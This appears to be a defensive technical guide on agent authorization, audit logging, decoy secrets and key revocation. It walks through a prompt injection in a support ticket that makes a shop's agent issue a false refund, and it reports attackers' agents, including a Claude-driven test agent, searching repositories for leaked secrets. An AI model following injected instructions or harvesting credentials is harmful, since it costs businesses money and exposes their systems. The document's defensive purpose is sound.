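Approval also fails outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what a command would do to their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, adds that users may keep approving out of habit or fatigue, so tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as permission for future actions.

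Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can make, imposing a pause after several approvals in a row, and occasionally testing approvers with harmless requests that look suspicious. He accepts that technical controls can't fully solve the problem. An operator should use fixed rules for everything those rules can cover and save human approval for a few serious actions, where the approver has time to check the facts.

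### Passing authority to another agent

Agents increasingly give parts of a task to other agents, and information about the user can get lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which the second agent gets only a partial description of the task, then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Anthropic describes a related problem in which the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorized. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before handing it over, when it can still compare the task with the user's request.

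The standard remedy is to ensure that authority can narrow but not widen as it passes from one agent to the next, as with the signed mandates described earlier. For example, an agent that needs another agent to summarize a document should give it permission to read the document but not to change it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the principle formally. Let *G₀* be the set of actions that the user allows the first agent to take, and *Gᵢ* the set that the agent *i* steps down the chain may take. Each agent can pass on only permissions it has, possibly with extra conditions, so *Gᵢ* ⊆ *Gᵢ₋₁*. By induction, *Gₙ* ⊆ *G₀*, so no agent in the chain can do anything that the user didn't allow the first agent to do.

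The proof assumes that a trusted component checks every step. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the permission it passes on, and the system rejects any attempt to widen it. The system then checks the whole chain of permissions, including whether anyone has revoked part of it, without relying on an earlier result. These checks can be fast; *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a system that took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

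Even when each agent's permissions are narrowed, several agents together can still do too much. Suppose the shop's support agent may refund $1,000 a day and gives ten other agents the same permission. Each stays within the original limit, but together the ten can refund $10,000 a day. *Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses this with a budget that the agents can't change. Software outside the agents tracks what they have done during a session and limits, among other things, irreversible actions and combinations of actions across different systems.

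Permissions of different types can combine too. An agent that can read customer records but can't send anything is fairly safe, and so is one that can send email but can't read the records. If the first can pass text to the second, together they can leak the records. The GitHub agent had both kinds of permission itself, since it could read private repositories and write to a public one. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that a series of authorized steps can have a result that nobody approved.

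Hartman recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across agents, though a new system needs time to learn what is normal. Hossain and colleagues instead use a monitor that tracks where data came from. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a report from raw invoice data and asks to email it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the monitor can block the email because it has recorded that the report came from raw data. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking the actions it flagged reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% and slightly hindered legitimate tasks.

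### Two refund requests

Suppose the customer's message in ticket 4817 contains hidden instructions to refund a different order for $900. The model follows them, and the agent sends the refund request to the broker. The broker rejects it because the order doesn't match the ticket and the amount is over $64. The broker doesn't need to detect the prompt injection to do this, and the payment service never receives the request.

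Now suppose the order arrived undamaged, but the customer's message contains hidden instructions to accept a claim that it was damaged. The agent asks the broker to refund $64 for order 20331 to the original card. User, agent, task, service, method, resource, volume and expiry all match the rule. The agent would have sent the same request if the order had been damaged, so the broker and the payment service can't distinguish the two cases. Dana couldn't either if her approval prompt showed only those eight facts.

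The daily limit at least restricts the loss. If the shop normally gives 12 genuine refunds a day at an average of $64, they use $768 of the $1,000 limit. That leaves room for three false refunds of the same size. An $800 limit would leave no room for false refunds of that size, but it would also delay genuine refunds on a slightly busier day.

The shop could catch some false claims with information from outside the ticket. The broker could look up the customer's earlier refunds and the delivery company's record, and send the request to Dana if either looked suspicious. She would then have only a few requests to review, and some evidence to judge them by.

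## Recording who used a key and for which request

Suppose the online shop learns a week later that order 20331 arrived undamaged, so the $64 refund was a mistake. It wants to know which agent session requested the refund, for which employee, and what text led the agent to request it. The shop's KMS, its broker and the payment service each keep a log that contains a different part of this information.

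### What each log contains

| Where a program uses the key | What the log contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a program that holds the master key | Nothing, unless the program keeps its own record | Everything |
| KMS | The calling role, time, network address, master key and encryption context | What the caller did with the plaintext, and usually the agent session, person and instruction |
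| Broker | The agent session, person, service, requested action and decision | Calls that bypass the broker, and what the agent read before it made the request |
| Outside service | The token or API key, the time and the action | The agent session, and the person if several people share the token |

A program that decrypts with a master key in its own memory, as in Posta's first arrangement, makes no call that another system could log.

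AWS records KMS calls in its CloudTrail logging service. AWS's *Decrypt* gives a sample entry in which a user named Alice decrypts data with the encryption context `Department: Engineering` and `Project: Alpha`. The entry omits the ciphertext and the plaintext. This keeps secrets out of the log, but an investigator can tell which secret Alice decrypted only if the context identifies it.

A key owner's log may not include every KMS request. According to AWS, when KMS refuses a caller from another AWS account, only the caller's account gets a log entry, so the key's owner may not notice the attempt. An operator can also exclude all KMS events from a log to reduce its volume, and CloudTrail can't recover the missing events later. The log does record this change of setting, as a `PutEventSelectors` event. An intruder with permission to change the setting could hide decryptions, so the operator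 should set an alert for that event.

A broker can usually record much more about a request than the outside service can. In Hartman's draft specification, each entry contains the agent session's identity, a hash of its request, the service and action, the decision, any human approver, and an identifier that links related entries. *AI Agent Identity*, by Zitadel, which sells login software, points out that a token may name the calling application but not the specific agent, and that most services' logs omit even the application. Zitadel recommends recording the agent and the user at the gateway when the service can't.

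The instruction is usually in the agent's own records, which vary widely. According to SenseOn, a security vendor, Claude Code writes local transcripts, the code editor Cursor keeps an administrators' log that excludes prompts and code, and an MCP server logs whatever its author chose. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic began offering companies full transcripts of Claude Code sessions on developers' machines. These transcripts can show what a session did, but not whether anyone had properly granted the access it used. They can also contain copies of secrets, so they need protection too.

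### 500 calls after one decryption

In this invented example, the shop's broker requests the data key from the KMS at 9:00, decrypts the payment key and keeps it in memory all day. The broker then makes 500 calls to the payment service for three employees, Dana, Eli and Farah. Thirteen of the calls are refunds, including the false refund at 14:32.

The KMS log has one entry for the whole day, for the broker's role decrypting a data key at 9:00. It contains nothing about what happened at 14:32. If the broker had restarted at noon, the log would have a second entry, which an investigator might mistake for more activity.

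The broker could ask the KMS again for every call. AWS's *Data key caching details* explains that without caching, AWS's encryption library requests key material for each operation, which may involve a KMS call. The cost is unlikely to matter, since Aegis-KMS's *Comparison*, a page promoting a competing key service, puts AWS's price at about $0.03 per 10,000 calls, which makes 500 calls well under a cent. But all 500 log entries would contain the same role, address and context. The investigator might match one to the refund by its time and still not know that the refund was for Dana.

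The shop can use the broker's log to trace the refund to a session if the broker gives each request an identifier and passes that identifier to the payment service. The shop finds the refund in the payment service's log, looks up its identifier in the broker's log, and learns that the refund came from a session Dana had started on ticket 4817. If the agent's software saved the same identifier, the shop can also find the right place in the transcript and read the customer's message.

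The broker has to create the identifier, because an agent under an attacker's control could reuse one from another session. The payment service also has to store it. Otherwise, the shop must match the two logs by time, order number and amount, which works for a refund but may not work for hundreds of similar lookups.

AWS links its logs the same way. In *Amazon EC2 example one*, a user creates an encrypted disk, and the disk's identifier appears both in the server log and in the encryption context in the KMS log. The KMS also gives every call a request identifier. If the shop's broker saved the request identifier from the 9:00 decryption with each of its 500 records, an investigator could trace each recorded call back to the decryption that made it possible.

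By default, MCP doesn't link the use of a key to the request behind it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, explains that tool calls are scattered across separate logs and carry no verifiable reference to the user's consent or the policy decision behind them. The operator's own software has to add that reference.

Putting the user's identifier in the encryption context may not show who used a key if the broker caches it. The context at decryption must match the one at encryption, so the shop would need to encrypt a separate copy of the payment key for each employee. Suppose the broker cached those copies after decrypting Dana's at 9:00, Eli's at 9:20 and Farah's at 15:10. The KMS log would have only those three entries. An investigator could infer that the 14:32 refund probably wasn't for Farah, but couldn't tell whether it was for Dana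 or Eli. A request identifier can't go in the context, because it doesn't exist yet when the shop encrypts the key.

| Question | KMS log alone | With the broker's log and a shared identifier | KMS log with the user in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many calls did the broker make? | Unknown; one decryption | 500 | Unknown; three decryptions |
| Who was the false refund for? | Unknown | Dana | Probably Dana or Eli |
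| Which agent session requested it? | Unknown | The session on ticket 4817 | Unknown |
| What was the instruction? | Unknown | The ticket, and the transcript if the shop kept it | Unknown |

The context is more useful in a store like Posta's, where each user has a different token. The log shows whose token the controller decrypted, although an investigator has to recalculate the keyed hash of each user's identifier to find the matching person. It still doesn't show who made the request. If a compromised controller decrypts Alice's token while she is on holiday, the entry will look normal. If each decryption has a separate grant, the investigator can compare the entry with the grant issuer's record of the login token it checked.

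### A role shared by many agents

Aegis-KMS's page describes an agent that signs 80 invoices in 20 minutes at 3 a.m. The log contains 80 signing calls by a role called `billing-signer`. If many agents use that role, nobody can tell which one made the calls or whose agent it was. Revoking the role would stop the legitimate agents as well as the rogue one. An encryption context couldn't help, because AWS doesn't support one for the asymmetric keys that produce such signatures.

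Organizations often run agents on shared keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells API management software, in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities. Teleport, which sells access software, describes the same problem in a service that runs small programs on demand, where CloudTrail logs show the program's role but not the person who triggered it.

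Aegis-KMS presents this as a gap in existing key services and offers its own product, then at a pre-alpha stage, as the answer. Its comparison table states that AWS KMS has no agent identity in its audit log. That is a fair description of a typical setup, but AWS has several fields that an operator could use to separate agents and people. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists those that describe the caller:

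| Field | What it contains | Whether it identifies the session or person |
|---|---|---|
| `arn` | The role and a session name | The agent session, if the operator gives each one its own login and name |
| `sourceIdentity` | The original user behind a temporary login | The person, if an administrator requires it |
| `onBehalfOf` | A user's identifier in AWS's staff login service | The person, but only for calls made through that service |
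| `invokedBy` | The AWS service that made the call | Neither |
| `encryptionContext` (in the request details) | Facts about the encrypted data | The secret's owner, if the operator includes it |

AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* recommends finding out who used a role through source identity, a value that stays with the user through later changes of role. The security company Red Canary demonstrated this by following one value through two changes of role and into a final call. The test used the value `followMe`, which shows that the caller can choose it. An administrator can restrict the permitted values, but an attacker who controls a server that requests logins for many users can still make it name the wrong user. A separate login service should therefore set the value after checking the user.

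One of AWS's agent products partly follows this approach. Its web users share a role, and AWS adds the user's identifier to each session. AWS logs the agent's calls to other services under a different role, so an investigator has to search the logs for both roles.

Some of AWS's other suggestions are too coarse for this purpose. AWS advises operators to create a role for each type of agent, which separates a billing agent from a coding agent but not two sessions of the same agent. Calls through AWS's own MCP server carry a `CalledViaAWSMCP` marker, according to an AWS workshop page. The marker separates agents' calls from people's. AWS says operators who run their own MCP servers have to add equivalent tags in code.

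Without such fields, investigators often rely on the role and network address. An AWS walkthrough of an attack connects a failed attempt to create a user with the later misuse of an AI model because both came from the same role and address. If 40 agents run on one server under one role, those details are the same for all of them.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside witnesses

An intruder who controls the broker may also be able to edit its log. A hash chain makes edits detectable by computing each record's hash from that record and the previous hash. If *rᵢ* is record *i* and H is a hash function, the record's hash is *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*). Suppose the false refund is record 352 of the day's 500. If the intruder changes its amount, the recomputed *h₃₅₂* and every hash after it will no longer match the stored values.

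A hash chain is weak protection by itself, because an intruder who can edit the whole log can also recalculate the hashes. Deleting the most recent records is even easier, since the remaining ones still form a valid chain. The operator therefore needs a signature that the intruder can't produce, or a copy of a recent hash that the intruder can't reach.

*Agent Authenticator* proposes an authenticator, which so far exists only as a design, that records each action it approves or refuses, including the agent, the person's mandate, the target and the outcome. The authenticator signs each record with a key that it keeps separate from the agent and from its own login keys. It regularly replaces this signing key, which is intended to stop someone who steals the current key from forging older records.

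Each time the authenticator signs a request to a service, it includes the latest hash in the chain, so every service has outside evidence of what the log contained. If the payment service has the hash for record 352 and the company's log later contains a different hash for that record, or ends at record 340, someone has altered or removed records. The authenticator also periodically registers hashes with a transparency service, which returns receipts that make later deletion detectable. It sends a signed "heartbeat" at regular intervals, so it is obvious if someone stops the authenticator.

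In this design, a break in the chain of records revokes the agent's credential, so a crash that loses one record could stop legitimate work. Only actions that need a credential pass through the authenticator. The agent's runtime can report other actions, such as edits to local files, but the design labels those reports separately because they come from the software that runs the agent.

Hartman relies more on separation. The components that approve requests and hold secrets can add log entries but can't change or delete them, and the log goes to write-once storage. If logging fails, the broker issues no credentials. This prevents an attacker from disabling the log and then working unobserved, but a logging outage also stops every agent. In an emergency, two people together can bypass the approval component for 30 minutes by default, and the log still records what happens.

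Hartman's summary lists hash-chain checks only in the most advanced of three deployment levels, so a basic installation could have an append-only log with no independent way to verify it. He accepts that an attacker who compromises both the broker and the log can defeat the design. Outside witnesses would still protect the records they had already seen.

None of these methods ensures that a record is true when a program first writes it. An attacker who controls the signing component can sign a false record, and the chain will preserve it. Even an accurate record doesn't prove intent. Otsuka and colleagues argue that an audit trail accurately records what an agent does, whether or not a prompt injection has taken over its reasoning. For the false refund, the shop would have a valid signature, an unbroken chain and a correct record that Dana's agent refunded $64 on ticket 4817. Dana intended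 the agent to handle the ticket, but the customer's hidden text caused the refund.

To investigate that, the shop needs to know what the agent had read. The broker can store a hash of Dana's instruction, which lets the shop check that nobody has changed the text since. The agent's software can also list the documents and messages it loaded before the request, but this list is weaker evidence because the attacker may have influenced the software.

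### A decrypted secret in n8n's error data

Detailed logs can leak secrets. NVD (2026) describes CVE-2026-77076, a flaw published in August 2026 that affected the n8n component for sending requests in GraphQL, a common format for web APIs. If the connection failed, the component passed on the original error, which included the request's headers and the decrypted credential. n8n then saved the error in the record of that workflow run, and any logged-in user with permission to read the run could see the credential.

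An ordinary outage at the other service could cause the failure without any action by an attacker. Versions 1.123.69, 2.33.4 and 2.34.1 fix the flaw.

The broker acceptance test described earlier, in which a test server repeats the request's headers, would miss a failure like this one, which occurs when no server responds. An operator can add a test that sends a dummy secret to an address that refuses connections, then search the saved errors for that secret.

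It is safer to list the fields a log may contain than to search for secrets to remove, because pattern matching can miss an unfamiliar format. For the shop's refunds, the rules might be:

| Part of the event | Keep | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Agent session, employee and task | Login tokens and signed proofs |
| Secret | Its name and version | Its value, and the data key |
| Request | Identifier, time, service, method, order number and amount | Authorization headers, cookies, credentials in the web address, and the rest of the body |
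| Decision | Result, version of the rule and any approver | The agent's stated reason, unless labeled as unverified |
| Response | Status code and refund number | Everything else |
| Error | Its type, and a message that the broker's developers wrote | The original error object |
| Instruction | A hash, and the identifiers of documents the agent read | The full text, which belongs in a store with tighter access |

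Recording the secret's version makes it possible to find every call that used a leaked key. The same rules should apply to the encryption context.

WorkOS uses a similar method for coding agents. Its logs contain hashes and short previews of prompts and commands, along with hashes of tool inputs and results. A secret near the start of a command could appear in the preview. If a message is short or predictable, someone could also guess it and check the guess by comparing plain hashes. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this.

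Even a log that contains no secrets can reveal a lot about employees. Otsuka and colleagues point out that investigators need to link events across agents and time, while privacy requires keeping those events unlinked, and they know of no framework that achieves both. The shop can at least limit who may search the log by employee.

### Decoy secrets and unusual decryption rates

A decoy secret is one that no legitimate program has a reason to use, so any use suggests an intruder. Posta recommends planting a few decoy rows in the credential store. If the controller calls the KMS to decrypt one, the encryption context in the log identifies the row and triggers an alert. Hartman also suggests watching for use of decoys at the outside service, which can catch a thief who decrypted the store on another machine and made no KMS calls.

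In the earlier illustration, an attacker decrypted 10,000 credentials at 100 a second. If the operator had added 10 decoys at random positions, an attacker who read the rows in any order without recognizing the decoys would reach the first one after an average of about 910 rows, or nine seconds. But if the alert took five minutes to arrive, as in that illustration, the attacker would already have finished, after about 100 seconds. The decoys would then mainly be evidence that someone had read the store.

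With separate grants, a decoy row belonging to a user who doesn't exist could trigger an alarm sooner. The grant issuer could raise the alarm as soon as the controller asked to decrypt that row, and it would refuse the request anyway.

The controller shouldn't contain a list of decoys, because an attacker who took it over could avoid them. Backup and re-encryption jobs may read every row, so the operator needs to exempt those jobs or expect alerts when they run. Decoys in project files can also produce false alarms, because a coding agent trying to fix a failed login might try any key it finds there.

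An alert on unusual decryption rates covers the real credentials too. On AWS, an operator can set one using the usage figures published for individual KMS keys. Thalassa Cloud's documentation page *KMS audit logging* recommends alerts for an unusual number of decryptions or for calls from outside the expected service accounts. Its list of typical log fields doesn't include an encryption context, so decoy rows may not work the same way with every KMS.

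If normal use reaches five decryptions a second, an attacker who makes one a second can stay under a simple rate limit and still read all 10,000 credentials in less than three hours. Counting how many different people's credentials are decrypted each hour makes such an attack easier to detect. If agents normally use the credentials of 500 people an hour, this attacker would raise the count to several thousand.

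Neither count would show misuse of a cached key, such as the shop's payment key. To catch it, the operator has to set the alert on the broker's own count of requests per agent session.

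## Revoking and rotating after an exposure

If the online shop gets an alert that someone has used a decoy from its credential store, it has to decide what to replace and in what order. Revoking a secret means making the outside service reject it. Rotating a secret means replacing it with a new value and then revoking the old one. Rotating a KMS master key leaves the secrets it protects unchanged.

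### Four kinds of exposure

The right response depends on what the intruder obtained.

| What happened | What the intruder can read | What to revoke first | Whether re-encryption helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret leaked | Whatever the secret gives access to at the outside service | That secret | No |
| A data key leaked | Every secret encrypted with that data key, if the intruder also has the ciphertext | Those secrets | Only for ciphertext the intruder hasn't copied, and only with a new data key |
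| A master key leaked | Every secret in any copy of the store the intruder has | Every secret in the store, most powerful first | Only for ciphertext the intruder hasn't copied, and only with a new master key and new data keys |
| An intruder misused permission to decrypt | Every secret the permission covered while the intruder had it | The permission, then the secrets | Not for secrets the intruder has read |

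Suppose an intruder has the master key and a copy of the database that holds the encrypted billing key. If the company re-encrypts its database under new keys, the intruder can still decrypt the copy with the old master key. The billing service checks only the billing key itself, so the intruder keeps access until the company revokes that key with the service.

A master key is most likely to leak where the operator stores the key itself, as in n8n. With a KMS, an intruder is more likely to misuse permission to decrypt, as at Vercel. The KMS log may then show which secrets the intruder decrypted. But the intruder may also have kept plaintext data keys. If the company encrypts a replacement secret with one of those old keys, the intruder can read it after copying the database again.

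### What rotating a master key leaves in place

When an operator turns on automatic rotation, AWS KMS creates new key material for the master key every 365 days by default. The operator can also start a rotation immediately. According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, after a rotation KMS encrypts with the new material, but keeps the old material and automatically uses it to decrypt older data. Rotation doesn't replace existing data keys or re-encrypt any data. The page states that "Key rotation will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key."

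After a rotation, the company's database contains the same ciphertext as before. An intruder with permission to decrypt also keeps that permission, since rotation doesn't change the key's other properties.

In separate guidance, AWS advises against rotating KMS keys unless a regulation or contract requires it, because the old key material is kept after rotation and can still decrypt the old data. This advice is reasonable for material that never leaves AWS's hardware, but less convincing when a company generates and imports its own, because the company's copy could leak. Rotation would then at least protect data encrypted afterward. The company couldn't simply delete the leaked material, because deleting any imported material stops the whole KMS key from working.

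To move away from a master key completely, the company has to create a separate KMS key and re-encrypt each stored secret with a new data key. Many programs refer to a KMS key by an alias, which the operator can point to the new KMS key. Changing the alias affects only new encryption, and AWS's *Rotate keys manually* tells operators to keep the old key enabled so they can still read older data. Once everything is re-encrypted, the company can disable the old key for a few weeks to see whether anything breaks. Deleting it would make any backups that depend on it unreadable.

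Re-encrypting a few thousand API keys takes minutes. Disks and databases take much longer because the operator has to copy the data to a new volume or build a new database from a re-encrypted snapshot, then switch over. Existing snapshots stay encrypted under the old key material, as AWS notes for its disk storage. Re-encrypting is most worthwhile when an intruder may have a key but hasn't yet obtained the ciphertext.

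### The order of work

If the intruder may still control the agent or its server, the company should work in this order:

1. Stop the agent and everything it started, and withdraw its permission to decrypt. Stop the broker too if the intruder may have reached it, because it could have decrypted secrets in memory. Keep the transcripts and logs.
2. Revoke the exposed secrets at the outside services.
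3. Issue replacements from a machine and an account that the intruder never controlled, and encrypt them with new data keys.
4. Re-encrypt the remaining secrets if a data key or master key leaked.
5. Search the logs from the earliest possible exposure until the revocation, and remove any users, keys or permissions that the intruder created.
6. Restore access, beginning with a read-only call to each service.

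If a key appeared in a public repository and no machine is compromised, the company can begin with the second step. It shouldn't wait for a full log search before revoking anything. A quick look at the logs may show which secrets to revoke first, but a lack of suspicious entries doesn't prove that nobody copied a secret.

Fixing the flaw that exposed the secrets matters as much as stopping the agent. *React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a campaign that took environment variables, cloud keys and AI API keys from vulnerable web servers and published them in public repositories. McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, advises operators to patch the server and then revoke every secret it could reach. If the patch will take hours, the operator can take the server offline and start revoking immediately.

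Deleting an exposed project doesn't revoke its secrets. After its April breach, Vercel told customers to replace their secrets before deleting a project or account, because the stolen values might still give access to production systems.

### Secrets that produce other secrets

Revoking an access token achieves little if the intruder also has the refresh token, because they can use it to get a new access token. The company has to revoke the refresh token or the user's whole authorization for the program. Even then, access tokens the intruder already has may keep working until they expire.

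The same problem arises with the private key of a GitHub App, which is used to obtain tokens that last an hour. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked App keys that still worked, some with administrator access. Short-lived tokens don't protect against someone who holds one of these keys.

Some secrets let whoever holds them read the replacements for other secrets. An intruder with an administrator's login to the secrets manager can collect each new value as the company stores it. A compromised build system poses the same risk if it delivers secrets to the company's programs.

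The company can therefore draw an arrow from secret A to secret B wherever someone holding A could obtain B or its replacement. It should revoke A before it issues a new B. The arrows may form a loop, for example when a build system can read the administrator's login and the administrator can change the build system. The company then has to shut off both before replacing either. The arrows restrict only the order of replacement, so the company can revoke the payment key at any time, and it should do so early because that key moves money.

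### How quickly agents find leaked secrets

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) described attackers who used ARTEX, a framework for AI-driven security testing, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organizations.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a December article by McDaniel that GitGuardian sponsored, gives the timing of one such attack. Five minutes after the agent began searching, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. When a batch of requests failed, the agent corrected its mistake in about 28 seconds. The article also cites an FBI alert that some intruders using ARTEX went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

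The five-minute figure counts from when the agent began searching, so it shows how little time an operator has once a search starts. It doesn't support the article's conclusion that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed, because the secret may have been public for years before the search.

The article also describes a laboratory test by GitGuardian. *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives more detail about the test's design. The researchers connected ARTEX to a Claude Sonnet model and gave it a simulated GitHub repository containing nine fake secrets. This version of ARTEX had no dedicated secret scanner and no access to real targets. The researchers ran it 15 times with five different prompts, some of which asked only for a general security assessment.

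The agent searched for secrets in nine of the 15 runs, starting within 6 to 13 seconds, and found eight of the nine secrets each time. One of the eight was an AWS key that had been deleted from the code but remained in the repository's history. The secret it missed was in a commit that no longer belonged to any branch. The model's restrictions kept the agent from using any of the secrets.

The test is good evidence that an agent can find secrets without a special tool, and that deleting a secret from the latest version of a file doesn't hide it. It is much weaker evidence of how soon an attacker would find a secret among the hundreds of millions of real public repositories. The agent also didn't search at all in six runs, so "eight of nine" overstates how reliable it was.

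Tests inside cloud accounts suggest similar speed. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX touched a decoy in all 59 AWS runs, mostly within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys, so it benefits from this result. Attackers' agents may also exaggerate what they achieve. Antipov reports that Amazon couldn't independently confirm everything such agents had logged.

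### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many owners never revoke a leaked secret. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories that ended in August 2025. When the credentials it found were tested in July 2026, 543,699 still worked. Half of the working credentials had been public for more than 784 days and a tenth for more than 6.3 years, and the oldest dated from 2009.

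The median of 784 days isn't the typical lifetime of a leaked secret because Truffle Security, which sells secret-scanning software, counted only secrets that still worked. That leaves out any that their owners revoked promptly. The snapshot was also almost a year old, so it excludes recent leaks. GitGuardian's retest of secrets from 2022 is a better guide because it followed one group over time. Most of those secrets still worked in January 2026.

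Owners can't rely on GitHub to prevent leaks or to get leaked secrets revoked. GitHub blocks many recognizable secrets before they reach a public repository, but 51.8% of the working credentials that Truffle Security found were of kinds that GitHub's default settings don't block. GitHub also reports some leaked tokens to the companies that issued them, but doesn't require those companies to revoke them.

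A secret that has been public for three years with no sign of misuse may not have interested anyone yet. Agents make it easier to look for such secrets, so the company should also revoke those that leaked long ago, even if the logs show nothing suspicious.

### Forty secrets in 400 minutes

In a hypothetical example, an intruder has copied 40 of a company's secrets. An employee needs 10 minutes to replace each one, including one minute to revoke the old value. If the employee replaces them one at a time, revoking each old value as the last step of its replacement, the job takes 400 minutes. The employee could instead revoke all 40 first and then create the replacements. An automated program needs 15 seconds for each secret.

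| Method | Revoked within five minutes | All 40 revoked after | Average time a stolen secret still works | Average interruption to each service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one at a time by hand | 0 | 400 minutes | 205 minutes | Little |
| Revoke all by hand, then replace | 5 | 40 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 204 minutes |
| Replace automatically | 20 | 10 minutes | About 5 minutes | Little, if every program picks up the new value |

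The second method shortens the exposure by a factor of ten without any new software, but it takes each service down for more than three hours on average. The downtime is probably worth it for a payment key, but not for a key that can only be used to read public exchange rates.

Now suppose that four of the secrets each let the intruder copy 1,000 customer records a minute, and the other 36 each allow 10 a minute. Replacing all 40 takes 400 minutes whatever the order. If the employee replaces the four powerful secrets first, the intruder can copy up to 181,000 records before the work is finished. If the employee replaces them last, the intruder can copy up to about 1.6 million.

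If some secrets take longer to replace than others, the employee can divide the damage each could cause per minute by the number of minutes needed to replace it, and start with the highest result. A secret that is quick to replace can then come before a slightly more dangerous one that would take an hour.

If eight of the 40 services can't replace keys automatically, a person still needs 80 minutes to replace those. Automated replacement will also give an intruder the new secrets within minutes if they can still read the company's secret store. GitGuardian recommends automating revocation and replacement. It sells products for managing leaked secrets, but its advice is sound as long as the company has shut the intruder out first.

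### Outages and unknown dependants

Replacing a secret breaks any program that still uses the old value. Some of these programs are easy to forget, such as a monthly reporting job or a former employee's script. Even a program the company knows about may have read the secret into memory when it started, so it will keep sending the old value until someone restarts it.

The inventory described earlier should list most of these programs, and the outside service's logs may reveal others. The operator doesn't need the secret itself to look up an AWS access key's owner and the last service that used the key. But the last use may have been the intruder's, and it doesn't show how many other programs depend on the key.

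In a planned rotation, the operator can leave both keys active for a few days and watch for programs that still use the old one. After a leak, that overlap gives the intruder a few more days of access. Regular planned rotations help the company find programs it forgot were using a key before it has to revoke one in a hurry. Where the service allows it, deactivating a key is safer than deleting it, since the operator can briefly turn it back on if something vital fails.

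### Letting an agent rotate secrets

Sorting through hundreds of possible leaks is tedious, so people may want to give the job to an agent. DevToCash's *Build a Secret Leak Triage Agent* (2026), an unsigned tutorial, describes one with fairly strict limits. A model judges whether a string flagged by a scanner looks like a real secret or a placeholder. A separate program checks whether the secret works, so the secret's value never enters the model's prompt. The only change the agent is allowed to make in AWS is to switch access keys between active and inactive. It must ask people to do anything else, including creating or deleting keys.

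AWS can't limit this permission to deactivation, so a compromised agent could turn a leaked key back on. DevToCash accepts this risk because the operator can reverse the change, but that wouldn't undo the theft of any data copied while the key was active. A small program between the agent and AWS could prevent reactivation by accepting only requests to deactivate keys.

Deactivating a key can also do harm. If the agent reads file names and commit messages that strangers wrote, a prompt injection might convince it that an important production key has leaked. The program that carries out the agent's requests should confirm the exposure independently, limit how many keys it will deactivate in an hour, and ask a person before deactivating any key on a short list of critical ones.

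Instructions in a prompt can't replace these limits. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, argues that prompts only guide an agent, which can act through any credential it finds. The rotation agent should run under its own account, which can't read the secret store, change the KMS policy or edit the logs. A program with no language model should create each new secret and put it in the store. That program can replace every secret the company has, so if an intruder reaches it, the company should revoke its login first.
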